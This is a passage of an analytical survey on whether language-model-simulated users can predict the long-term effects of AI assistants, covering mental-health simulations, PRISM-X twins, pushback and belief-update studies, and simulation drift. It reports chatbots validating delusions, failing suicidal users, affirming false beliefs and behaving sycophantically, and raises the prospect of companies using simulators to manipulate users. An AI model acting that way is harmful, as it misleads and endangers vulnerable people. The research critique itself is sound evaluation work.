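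The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire covers the past two weeks, including sleep and appetite. Ten rounds of chat can't change how someone slept last week, and a simulated patient has no sleep to report. Its score rises because GPT-4o has read the conversation and predicts how a patient who had just been through it would answer. To trust the score, we would already need to know that GPT-4o can predict how such conversations affect people. Otherwise, the score may only reflect how bleak the conversation was.

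The experiment also lacks a control condition in which the same patients fill in the questionnaire after talking to a bland character, or after no conversation. The team minimised the randomness in the answers, but discussing one's delusions for ten rounds could itself affect the scores, whichever character the patient talks to. Rates above 90 percent with such different characters suggest that this may be happening. Comparisons between characters are safer. In the Roar style, depression scores rose after 21 percent of conversations with a demon character, compared with 100 percent for Alex, though these figures come from only three patients.

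The team also built a safeguard, EmoGuard, which reads the chat every three turns and advises the character on how to reply. With EmoGuard, the share of conversations with a rise of 5 or more points fell from 9.4 percent to zero for Alex in the Roar style. But in the first experiment, the rate for the same character and style was 29.2 percent without the safeguard. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the rate can vary that much without a safeguard, a drop from 9.4 percent to zero is weak evidence that EmoGuard works. Qiu and colleagues say that their simulated users' states don't reflect the risks to actual patients.

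### Simulating the week between conversations

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to simulating harm that builds over weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro played 15 patients with alcohol problems, who had therapy sessions with six AI systems. The 369 sessions average about four per pairing of patient and system, or roughly a month of weekly therapy.

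Each patient has ten ratings from 1 to 5, for traits such as hopelessness, craving and belief in their ability to stay sober. The model first interprets each message from the AI therapist in light of the patient's beliefs. It then updates the ratings, explains the change, chooses a way of coping and writes a reply. For example, a patient who believes he is beyond help might see advice to stop drinking altogether as proof that he will fail. His hopelessness would rise from 4 to 5, and he might answer, "Easier said than done."

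After the session, a language model writes a diary of the patient's next week and updates the ratings again. It also determines whether the patient has relapsed, left therapy or attempted suicide, and how much the therapist was to blame. The next session starts from these results.

In this simulation, unlike Mia's, a bad reply can change what happens to the user, but a language model determines how much a bad session still matters days later. The framework also links certain ratings to outcomes in advance, such as hopelessness and isolation to suicide, based on clinical theory. A simulated patient's death therefore shows what is plausible under the theory and the model, not how often it would happen to people. Steenstra and colleagues emphasise, among other problems, that AI therapists validated delusions and failed to calm suicidal patients. A clinician can confirm both problems from the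 transcripts without relying on the diary.

### Steinhardt's division

In an online post, Jacob Steinhardt of the AI research organisation Transluce proposed splitting the problem into two questions. The first is whether a certain AI behaviour has a certain psychological effect on people, which he would answer with existing psychology, longitudinal studies and expert judgement. The second is how prone a particular system is to that behaviour, which he would measure with simulated users. He would also use longitudinal studies to check that the two answers fit together as expected.

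On this view, a simulated user only has to resemble a person closely enough that the assistant behaves the same way towards it. It doesn't have to suffer as a person would, so a short simulation is enough. The failure patterns above fit this view well because they describe what assistants do. The label "harmful" is less straightforward, because when GPT-5-mini applies it, the label is also a judgement about the effect on people, which is the subject of the first question.

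Steinhardt agrees that studying long-term effects probably requires data from real people. He points to *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, in which economists paid a random group of users to stop using Facebook and measured how their well-being changed. The AI deactivation trial described earlier used a similar approach. This avoids exposing anyone to harm, but it measures the effect of using the product at all, so it can't isolate the effect of one behaviour, such as romanticising a user's attachment to the assistant. Researchers will probably still have to rely on case reports and clinical judgement for the most harmful behaviours.

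### When a worsening user provokes the behaviour

The division is simplest if an assistant behaves the same way towards everyone. If it behaves differently towards people in different states, its overall rate of a behaviour is

$$f = \sum_s P(s)\,f(s)$$

where $f(s)$ is how often it shows the behaviour to a user in state $s$, and $P(s)$ is the share of exchanges with users in that state. Suppose an assistant affirms a false belief in 5 percent of replies to calm users and 40 percent of replies to alarmed ones. A short simulation with calm users would find a rate of 5 percent. If 30 percent of real exchanges are with alarmed users, the true rate is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 15.5 percent. The feedback loop works through $P(s)$, because affirming false beliefs may make more users alarmed.

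*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this dependence on the user. It shares three authors with the missed-lunch simulation. In 810 conversations of up to ten turns, a simulated user with one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or insecure attachment, pursued one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. Across the nine chatbots, replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, especially with users vulnerable to mania or psychosis. Part of the rise may have come from instructing the simulated users to provoke a safety failure. But healthy simulated users with the same aims drew less concerning replies, so the vulnerability mattered too.

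The team then took about 500 conversations and found the first reply in each that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern. When the team replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. This is direct evidence that a user's state can provoke the behaviour. In a second test, the team replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one and continued the conversation. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower for concern than in the original version, with no clear sign that the difference was fading. The scores could have fallen because the user was answering a different reply, or because the chatbot could read the safer reply as part of the conversation.

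Clinicians' ratings give the automated scores some support. Ratings by 27 doctors correlated with the automated scores at 0.49, slightly above the 0.41 correlation between one doctor's ratings and another's, though the doctors saw only single exchanges.

Dividing the work this way can account for this loop, but simulations would have to report $f(s)$ for every state rather than one overall rate, and human studies would have to measure how people move between states after different replies. Staged scripts are useful for estimating the rate in each state. Euryale's rate of harmful replies was 14 points higher than Llama's at stage 1 and 35 points higher at stage 4, so a test with only mildly distressed users would understate the difference.

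But $f(s)$ may also depend on how the user reached state $s$. An assistant that has affirmed someone's suspicions for weeks has those replies in its context or saved notes, and the second test suggests that they would affect what it writes next. In the chat logs discussed earlier, chatbots also tended to keep responding as they had before. Testing an assistant on a new user who is already at stage 4 could therefore make it look safer than it would be with a user it had helped reach that stage. Teams could check this by giving the assistant the same late-stage messages after different histories, including real ones that users have donated.

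### Could companies use the simulators to manipulate people?

A program that predicts which replies will unsettle people could also help a company find such replies. Steinhardt takes this worry seriously but thinks simulators add little to what an unscrupulous company can already do. His simulations measure short-term responses, and a company with many users can optimise for those directly, as Meta's experiment with heart reactions showed. He argues that simulators mainly help outside evaluators, because they allow like-for-like comparisons between systems and don't require many users.

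That last advantage would also help a fraudster or a propaganda office without users of its own. Even a large company might prefer simulated users, who can't complain, leave or talk to a journalist. For now, simulators imitate people poorly, which offers some protection because tricks that work on a simulator may fail on people.

The reply also depends on the simulations being short. A company that wanted to make users dependent over six months would have to wait six months for each experiment on real people, and some users might notice and leave. If a simulator could accurately predict that effect in an afternoon, the company could test hundreds of versions before releasing one. Steinhardt's argument therefore applies to the simulators he proposes to use, but not to one that accurately predicts long-term effects, because a company can't easily get those predictions from its own users.

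## Do simulated users converse and judge like real ones?

To predict how months of using an assistant affect people, simulated users need to write and prefer what real people would. The most direct way to check this is to run the same experiment on both real and simulated users. *PRISM-X* did this by giving each participant a simulated twin.

### Five hundred people and their twins

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI assistants to behave and rated replies from 21 language models. In September 2025, 530 of them returned to compare four assistants, all versions of Meta's Llama. One was the standard model, and two were trained further on the 2023 ratings. One of those two also had a component that had learned each participant's tastes. The fourth had a description of the participant in its instructions.

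Each participant completed four trials, one each on a topic of their choice, something that reflected their values, a controversial subject, and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they sent one opening message to all four assistants, chatted with them side by side for at least two minutes without knowing which was which, and ranked them. They also rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o then played every participant, using a persona that contained the person's demographics, self-description and statement of what they wanted from an AI. In the judgement condition, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the assistants. In the dynamic condition, it received only the topic, held its own conversations with the four assistants, and then ranked them.

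### Matching averages, mismatched individuals

After excluding trials with technical errors, the team compared the remaining 1,855 and used the rankings to estimate how often each of the four assistants would come first. For people, the estimates were 0.31 for the assistant that had learned individual tastes, 0.30 for the one trained only on pooled ratings, 0.22 for the standard model and 0.17 for the one with a written description. The estimates for the twins correlated with these at 0.99 in the judgement condition and 0.98 in the dynamic one. Either condition would have been enough for a developer who only wanted to know whether the extra training had helped.

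To compare individuals, the team used Kendall's tau. Four assistants form six pairs. If a person and their twin put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the team also turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the one they gave directly. This human self-consistency baseline is a more realistic ceiling than 1.

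| Compared with the person's ranking | Average tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Twin, judgement condition | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Twin, dynamic condition | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The average human ranking, given to everyone | about 0.18 | about 31% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

*The fourth row is a calculation from the win rates in* PRISM-X.

A tau of 0.22 means that a person and their twin agreed on about 61 percent of pairs, when guessing would give 50 percent. A simulator that gave everyone the same average ranking (fourth row) would have come close to the twins in the judgement condition and had a higher tau than them in the dynamic condition. The twins' success therefore depended little on knowing whom they were simulating. The average-ranking simulator couldn't replace a study, though, because it would need human data to calculate the average.

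Averages can match in this way because individual errors cancel. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer assistant A and 40 prefer B. A simulator that chooses A for 60 users gets the average exactly right, but if it picks those 60 at random, its choices match the users' own only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Like people, the twins tended to prefer longer, more specific and more flattering replies, which the two assistants with extra training produced more often. The main text reports that flattery influenced people and twins equally. But in the appendix's analysis, which accounts for reply length, each extra point of flattery on a ten-point scale multiplied an assistant's odds of coming first by 1.18 among people and about 1.32 among twins in the dynamic condition.

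GPT-4o tends to favour whichever assistant it reads first. The program shuffled the assistants, so without position bias each position should have won 25 percent of the time. Among people, the last position won 28.6 percent of the time and the others about 24 percent each. Among twins in the dynamic condition, the first position won 44.9 percent of the time and the last only 7.2 percent. Shuffling spreads this bias evenly over the four assistants, so it cancels out on average, but it can still decide an individual twin's ranking.

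### Why a long simulation needs the right individuals

Suppose a certain style of reply raises confidence in a false belief by one point per session, but only in the same 10 percent of people each time. After 60 sessions, those people have gained 60 points and everyone else has gained nothing, so the average gain is 6. Now suppose a simulator also makes 10 percent of users susceptible in each session, but picks them at random each time. The average gain is again 6, but almost nobody gains more than 13 points. A researcher who compared only the averages would find a perfect match after every session and miss the people who gained 60 points.

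This problem grows over time because the assistant's replies depend on what the user says. If Ruth's twin raises doubts that Ruth doesn't have, the assistant responds to those doubts, which affects what the twin says next, and the twin's history with the assistant becomes less and less like Ruth's. *PRISM-X* provides some evidence of this. The twins did much better when they judged the person's actual conversations than when they held their own, even though the conversations lasted only a few turns.

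### Polite, chatty and alike

Simulated users favoured familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real users raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or UK immigration. The team attributes this difference to safety training that makes models avoid starting such conversations. Real users also discussed the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended.

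The simulated conversations were also more alike than the human ones. The team measured how far apart in meaning each pair of users' messages were. In every topic area, more than 90 percent of simulated pairs fell below some cutoff distance, compared with fewer than 10 percent of human pairs. The contrast was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. GPT-4o's very low randomness setting probably contributed to the similarity.

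GPT-5.4 scored how the users wrote, on scales from 1 to 10.

| Trait | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and agreeing with the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating phrases from the persona | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Sounding natural | 7.28 | 2.27 |

Some of this may come from the instructions, which included a sample conversation where the user asks for the assistant's favourite kind of music and then mentions liking rock and indie, a detail copied from the persona. A model that imitates this example will be chatty and repeat its persona. A different prompt might have narrowed the gap.

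The assistants also behaved differently with simulated users, scoring 0.41 points higher for sycophancy and 1.25 points higher for expressing opinions than they did with people. The opposite reactions to flattery mentioned earlier were small, and the team measured them only in the two assistants with extra training. For each extra point of flattery from the user, the assistant's reply became 0.15 points more sycophantic with a person and 0.08 points less sycophantic with a simulated user. The effect of the assistant's sycophancy on the user's flattery was the same in both cases, at 0.057.

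This difference in sign matters less than it might seem within one conversation, because flattery between people and these assistants fades within a few turns. By the growth condition given earlier for the missed-lunch simulation, the human loop would escalate only if its product of influences were above about 0.51, and it is about 0.009. But a simulation of several months would still be wrong about whether flattery draws more flattery, which is the kind of effect it is supposed to detect.

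GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and *PRISM-X* calls its method common but relatively naive. Other studies have simulated users with newer models, and they allow partial comparisons.

### Conversations without friction

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compared about 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas, from cybersecurity to songwriting, with simulated conversations about the same tasks. The simulators included GPT-4o-mini, the newer GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemma 3. Each played either "a human user" or a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

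The real users left out context, made mistakes and seldom praised the assistant, which the researchers call friction. They wrote about 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 as a generic user and 2,102 with a tailored persona. Most of the simulated users made fewer language errors, and they gave far more positive feedback and revealed more about their relationships and plans. The newer GPT-5.2 was closer to people than GPT-4o-mini in feedback and emotion but further from them in length.

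An assistant's job is easier when a contented user gives it clear, complete requests, so the researchers warn that tests with simulated users may overstate how well it performs. Counting completed tasks is one way to check for this.

### Whose behaviour do they reproduce?

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which an assistant helps an online shopper, for example by changing an order or returning an item. A task succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the right state and the assistant has given the user all the required information. Across 115 tasks, the same assistant, GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the shopper and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the assistant.

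The team then recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to work on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was based on the number of successes in five earlier runs with GPT-4o as the shopper, from zero to five, so success with simulated users averages 50 percent by construction. With US participants, the average was 45.2 percent, but success rates differed more at some difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, where simulated users had never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8 percent of the time. On tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60 percent of the time, people succeeded 39.0 percent of the time.

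Chance explains part of this pattern. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and being counted as impossible. More runs with the same simulated users would probably have produced some successes on the "impossible" tasks too. This affects the comparison with every group of people in the same way, so it is less likely to explain the differences between groups.

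| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The assistant's success rate did not differ statistically significantly between countries, but it did between speakers of the two US dialects when the team included all ages. The gap between dialects grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the assistant succeeded on 52.1 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second group had only 22 people. One simulated population can't match both groups, and an overall average would hide the mismatch.

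Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to find out what had gone wrong. The user alone was responsible for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulated users. People misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. Simulated users followed instructions more exactly and were more polite. They used words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39 percent of their messages, compared with 20 percent for people.

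### Disputing their own opinions

Politeness doesn't necessarily make simulated users agreeable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Simulators read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model then judged whether the real and simulated messages pushed back, for example by doubting what the assistant had said.

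| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Luna (OpenAI, GPT-6 family) | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Sol 6.1 (OpenAI) | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

*Luna and the real users shown are from 1,777 conversations. Sol had slightly more, and each Claude model about 195.*

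Huang subtracts the second column from the first and compares the difference with that of real users. People pushed back 12 points more after a challenge, while Luna's rate did not change. Sonnet and Opus also pushed back more after a challenge, but their rates were far higher than people's in both cases. A simulator can therefore disagree about as often as people do but at the wrong moments, or respond to the right moments but disagree too much.

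When challenged, Luna often claimed that the assistant had misread the request. In about half of the examined messages of this kind, Luna was insisting in different words. Counting these messages as pushback would shrink Luna's shortfall from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. It pushed back 16 percent of the time when the assistant endorsed an opinion that a language model had judged correct, and 58 percent of the time when the opinion had been judged incorrect. Real users pushed back 12 percent of the time in the latter case. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

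Language models produced the labels, and the main judge of correctness was from the same model family as Luna, so the two may have classified the same statements as incorrect. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged about 150 of the challenges instead, Luna's pushback still doubled when the assistant was wrong, from 25 to 50 percent, but people's also nearly doubled, from 14 to 27 percent. The contrast over endorsed falsehoods is large enough that it is probably real, but a check with human judges would make it much more convincing.

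### When to trust an unfinished answer

Relying on an assistant affects what people come to believe and whether they keep practising a skill. In the Rel-A.I. experiment, 50 people read questions, each with the start of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) later gave the 90 questions from that experiment to open language models.

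| How certain the AI sounded | People | Mistral Small | Phi 3.5 mini | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain ("I'm certain it's") | 87% | 43% | 93% | 10% |
| Moderately certain ("I think it's") | 54% | 33% | 93% | 13% |
| Unsure ("I'm not sure it's") | 9% | 11% | 77% | 0% |

*Share of answers relied on, averaged over five subjects. Mistral Small's figures are the probabilities it gave to relying.*

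As simulated users, Phi relied on almost every answer and Qwen on almost none. Mistral Small came closest to people overall, but confident wording raised its reliance by only 32 points, compared with 77 for people. People relied slightly more on answers about mathematics than on those about law. Mistral Small's differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming no difference would have been off by 4.6.

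The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so these results don't apply to the strongest current models. Wang and Hu had only average rates for the people, so it's unknown how well the models match individuals. They also had to guess which questions had appeared with which wording.

### Which way the errors would push a long simulation

| Difference from real users | Likely error over many sessions |
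|---|---|
| Clear, complete requests and frequent praise | Overstates how useful and satisfying the assistant is |
| Rarely leaving or changing the subject | Overstates exposure to the assistant |
| Treating it as a friend from the first message | Overstates early attachment and hides later growth |
| Less variety between users | Understates how many people end up with extreme outcomes |
| Disputing false opinions that the user should hold | Understates spirals of false belief |
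| Reacting weakly to confident wording | Understates the influence of an overconfident assistant |

These directions are inferred from short conversations and can depend on the model. The flattering users that GPT-4o simulates would probably accept too much from an assistant, while Luna would dispute too much. Whether simulated users change their minds as people do is a separate question, because someone can object politely and still be persuaded.

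A difference in pushback can reverse a long-term result. Suppose Ruth's belief about magnesium is false and the assistant endorses it once a day. Her confidence rises by one point each time she accepts the endorsement and falls by one each time she disputes it. Over 60 days, she gains about 45 points at the real users' pushback rate of 12 percent but loses about 10 at Luna's rate of 58 percent. The assistant is equally agreeable in both cases, but it would look harmless in the simulation.

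We also can't assume that errors in opposite directions cancel. A simulation that overstates exposure and understates persuasion might give a plausible average for this assistant but an inaccurate one for a version that people use less or that sounds more confident.

### Attempts at better simulators

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. Huang showed Luna users' real replies in three similar situations. Its overall rate of pushback fell to about 24 percent, closer to people's, but it still pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements. It worked better to tell Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The difference between its pushback rates after challenges and endorsements rose to 12 percentage points, close to the 10 points for people in the same sample. Luna disputed its own false opinions less often (41 percent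 of the time, down from 57), but it disputed challenges that it judged wrong almost as often as before. The improvement may show that Luna followed the instruction about what to react to, rather than that it simulated users more realistically.

*User Simulation via Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that most researchers simulate users with the wrong kind of model, an assistant instead of a base model. A base model has learned only to continue text written by many people. Training it to be a helpful assistant suppresses the ambiguity and variety typical of ordinary users. In the dissertation's tests, base models predicted human messages better than assistants did and preserved more variety in words and meaning. In one of its methods, a base model writes the user's messages while an assistant model supervises.

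Simulators can also be trained on real users' messages. UserLM, from *Flipping the Dialogue*, was trained on WildChat. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* measured how far UserLM's behaviour was from that of real users, on a scale where zero means the two distributions are identical.

| Simulator | Purpose of messages | Feedback | Emotion | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 |
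| GPT-4o-mini, generic user | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored persona | 29.6 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic user | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored persona | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 |

UserLM's error in feedback was about a quarter of GPT-5.2's, though familiarity with the data may explain part of this advantage, since some of the test conversations came from WildChat, which UserLM was trained on. UserLM wrote only 90 words per conversation, used a much less varied vocabulary than people, and did not express the sadness that real users did when writing songs and poems. The program rejected messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which may explain some of the brevity.

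Richer personas may not make simulated users more realistic. In the table, a tailored persona made both GPT models reveal even more than they did without one, probably because they tended to use every detail. When Wang and Hu varied the personas, Phi's error in overall reliance fell from 38 to 20 points, but its error in differences between subjects rose from 10 to 17. In *PRISM-X*, starting the twin with the person's real opening message left its tau at about 0.1.

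The Berkeley dissertation builds personas from life stories instead of lists of traits. A base model writes the stories in response to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself", and a program matches them to the demographics of a population. Base models given these stories came closer to the distribution of answers in a Pew Research Center survey than those given other kinds of persona, including for under-represented groups.

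That improvement is in population averages, and even GPT-4o's twins reproduced those averages well when ranking assistants. The scores in the table also pool many users' messages, so a simulator could match all of these distributions and still give Ruth another person's reactions.

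## Do simulated users change their minds as people do?

A simulated user can write like a particular person and still react differently from that person to an argument. This matters a great deal in a long simulation, because each round starts from the belief the previous round produced. Two studies from 2026 tested single belief changes. Both recorded people's beliefs before and after they read other people's opinions, then gave language models the same material and compared the models' belief changes with those of the people.

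### Three comments and a second answer

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

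Six language models then simulated every participant. Each model received the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, along with the same three comments, and predicted the second rating and the ranking.

| Model | Average difference | p-value | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
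| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.90 |

*The average difference is the person's second rating minus the simulated one. The last column ignores the direction of the error.*

The researchers required a p-value below 0.0083 because they were testing six models. Only Llama met this threshold, showing a clear bias in one direction.

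Newer and larger models were not always better. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and much better than GPT-5.2. The team also tested 18 other models and found that larger ones within a family usually made smaller errors. But the largest dense Qwen3.5 model had an average error of 0.78, slightly larger than the older Qwen3-32B's. The Claude and GPT models here are older than those in Huang's pushback study, so the ranking may already be out of date.

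### Why an average difference near zero proves little

As in *PRISM-X*, individual errors can cancel out in an average. A model that wrongly softened every strong view by one point could still have an average difference near zero. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference in the table but the second-largest errors.

Errors in different groups can also cancel out. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income." After the comments, people's support for a basic income fell by similar amounts with the original wording (0.43 points) and the negated wording (0.36). Among Gemini's simulated users, support fell by 0.54 points with the original wording but only 0.05 with the negated wording. The wording affected the simulated changes far more than the real ones, although Gemini's average difference across all topics was close to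 zero.

A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small bias. The p-value for GPT-5-Mini's average difference implies a margin of error of about 0.07 points either way, so a steady bias of 0.05 points per update would fit the data. If nothing counteracted it, that bias would add up to 3 points over 60 rounds, on a scale 4 points wide.

The sizes of the errors are hard to judge without a baseline. A simulator that always repeated a person's first rating would be wrong only by however much that person's rating changed. Many participants didn't change their rating at all, so this baseline could be hard to improve on, but the main results don't include it.

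### How the simulated changes differed

The distribution of second ratings differed significantly from the human one for all six models. Most models predicted too many neutral views and too few extreme ones. People's views also became slightly more balanced after they read the comments, but less than the models predicted.

People tended to keep their first rating. The simulated users changed theirs more often, but usually by less than the people who did change. This difference could mislead a study of long-term effects. A simulated user who shifts a little after every conversation produces the gradual change that researchers are looking for, while the person being simulated might have ignored most of the conversations and changed her mind after one.

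The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Their average scores on Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement from *PRISM-X*, were between −0.04 and 0.02, about what random rankings would get. The models gave much the same ranking whichever person they were simulating, but people often disagreed about which comment was best, so no single ranking could match them all well. Participants ranked the comments only once, so we don't know how consistent each person's rankings are, which would limit how well any simulator could do.

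This limits what we can learn from a simulation about an assistant's style. If two assistants make the same point in different ways, a simulator that can't tell which version convinces whom may also misjudge which assistant is more persuasive. However, Pohl and colleagues caution that they didn't test whether the comments the models ranked highest shifted the models' own ratings more.

### When the model has to guess the starting view

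In the main test, the researchers gave the models each person's real first rating. When they withheld it and had the models predict both ratings, all six models got the distribution of first ratings wrong, again predicting too few extreme views. The second ratings they predicted were significantly biased in every case (p < 0.0001).

Demographics and personality scores were a poor substitute for the first rating. Removing one or both from the personas for three of the models had no consistent effect on the average difference. In the human data, these traits had little connection with how people changed their minds. A persona for Ruth should therefore include her belief about magnesium, measured beforehand, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from her age and former job.

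Pohl and colleagues conclude that fidelity gets worse as simulated beliefs move away from a human starting point. Their experiment shows that a wrong starting view leads to a wrong final one, but not that the model also becomes worse at simulating change. If a simulated user starts at "agree" when the person strongly disagrees, its second rating will probably be wrong even if it responds to the comments exactly as someone who agreed would. To test for such a decline, researchers would have to compare the simulated user with people who held its starting view.

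### Following other people's opinions

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated an earlier experiment about immigration and about oil and fuel. In each of three rounds, participants rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 4, saw other people's ratings and could revise their own. They then chose whom to follow in later rounds. Twelve open models simulated 341 of the participants using only their demographics and personality scores, so the models had to come up with the first rating themselves.

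The models' first ratings matched people's poorly, with a correlation of 0.31 at best. People's ratings averaged 2.25, compared with 1.45 for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and 2.55 for the other models. Two thirds of the statements were false, so the reasoning models may have been rejecting claims that people believed.

The simulated users also changed their ratings more than people did. To measure conformity, the team correlated the change in each user's rating with the gap between the user's first rating and the average of the ratings they saw. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. Eleven of the twelve models scored higher, eight of them significantly, with a maximum of 0.55. The researchers conclude that language models conform more than people do.

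That conclusion may be right, but this measure can't separate conformity from inconsistency. The first rating is subtracted on both sides of the correlation, so a user who gave an unusually high first rating will tend to have a negative gap and a negative change, even if other people's opinions had no effect. A simulated user that ignored other people's opinions and picked a new rating at random would score between about 0.5 and 0.7, assuming its ratings varied as much as other people's. The team also used a fairly high randomness setting, which could make ratings less consistent. Having the models rate each statement twice without seeing other opinions would show how much of the score comes from inconsistency.

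The human participants completed the three rounds one after another, but the simulated users started each round with no memory of earlier ones. Within a round, they remembered their first rating when they revised it. Proma and colleagues say they separated the rounds because longer histories might not have fitted into the smaller models' context, and to stop a mistake in one round from affecting the next.

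Simulating each round separately makes sense for measuring errors within a round, but it doesn't test whether errors accumulate across rounds. The 1,023 samples are separate rounds, not 341 simulations of three rounds each. In a real long-term simulation, a user who had conformed too much in round one would start round two with the wrong belief, and might then conform to something else. The team could measure this by running the three rounds in sequence and checking whether the gap between simulated and real ratings grows.

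### How small errors add up

In what Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift, simulated beliefs move, round by round, away from the range in which the simulator matches people. This happens within a single run, unlike user drift, in which a condition unintentionally changes who the simulated user is.

As an invented example, take a person whose view is 6 on a 7-point scale and stays there. Her simulated twin starts at 6 too, but each round takes it 3 percent of the way towards the midpoint of 4. After $t$ rounds, its view is

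$$x_t = 4 + 2 \times 0.97^t$$

In round one, the simulated opinion moves by 0.06 to 5.94, a change that a single-round test could easily miss. It falls to 5.47 after 10 rounds, 4.80 after 30, and 4.32 after 60. The simulator makes the same proportional error every round, but by round 60 a person with a strong opinion looks almost undecided.

If another twin starts at 2, it rises to 3.68 over the same 60 rounds. The average of the two stays at 4, so a researcher who recorded only the average would see nothing wrong. If the researcher also looked at the spread, they might conclude that the assistant had settled the disagreement. The belief-spiral and lock-in simulations described earlier ran for 100 rounds or more, which is long enough for an error of this size to matter.

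There is still little direct evidence for drift. Pohl and colleagues tested only one update and inferred the danger of drift from it. Chuang and colleagues came closer to testing drift directly, using their recorded three-round group discussions. They compared the model's errors when it continued from what people had actually written with its errors when it continued from its own earlier messages and those of its simulated partners. Errors were larger in the second case, even after the model had been trained on human discussions. But the discussions lasted less than half an hour, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the model's own mistakes from that of its partners'.

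A longer experiment gives a rough idea of how fast views can move. In *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026), pairs of simulated speakers debated for 15 rounds, starting at −0.75 and 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the speakers simply reconsidered their position after each message, the average gap between them shrank from 1.5 to 1.12, or about 2 percent per round if the rate was steady. No people took part, so we can't tell how much of this movement was an error.

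### When simulated users become more extreme

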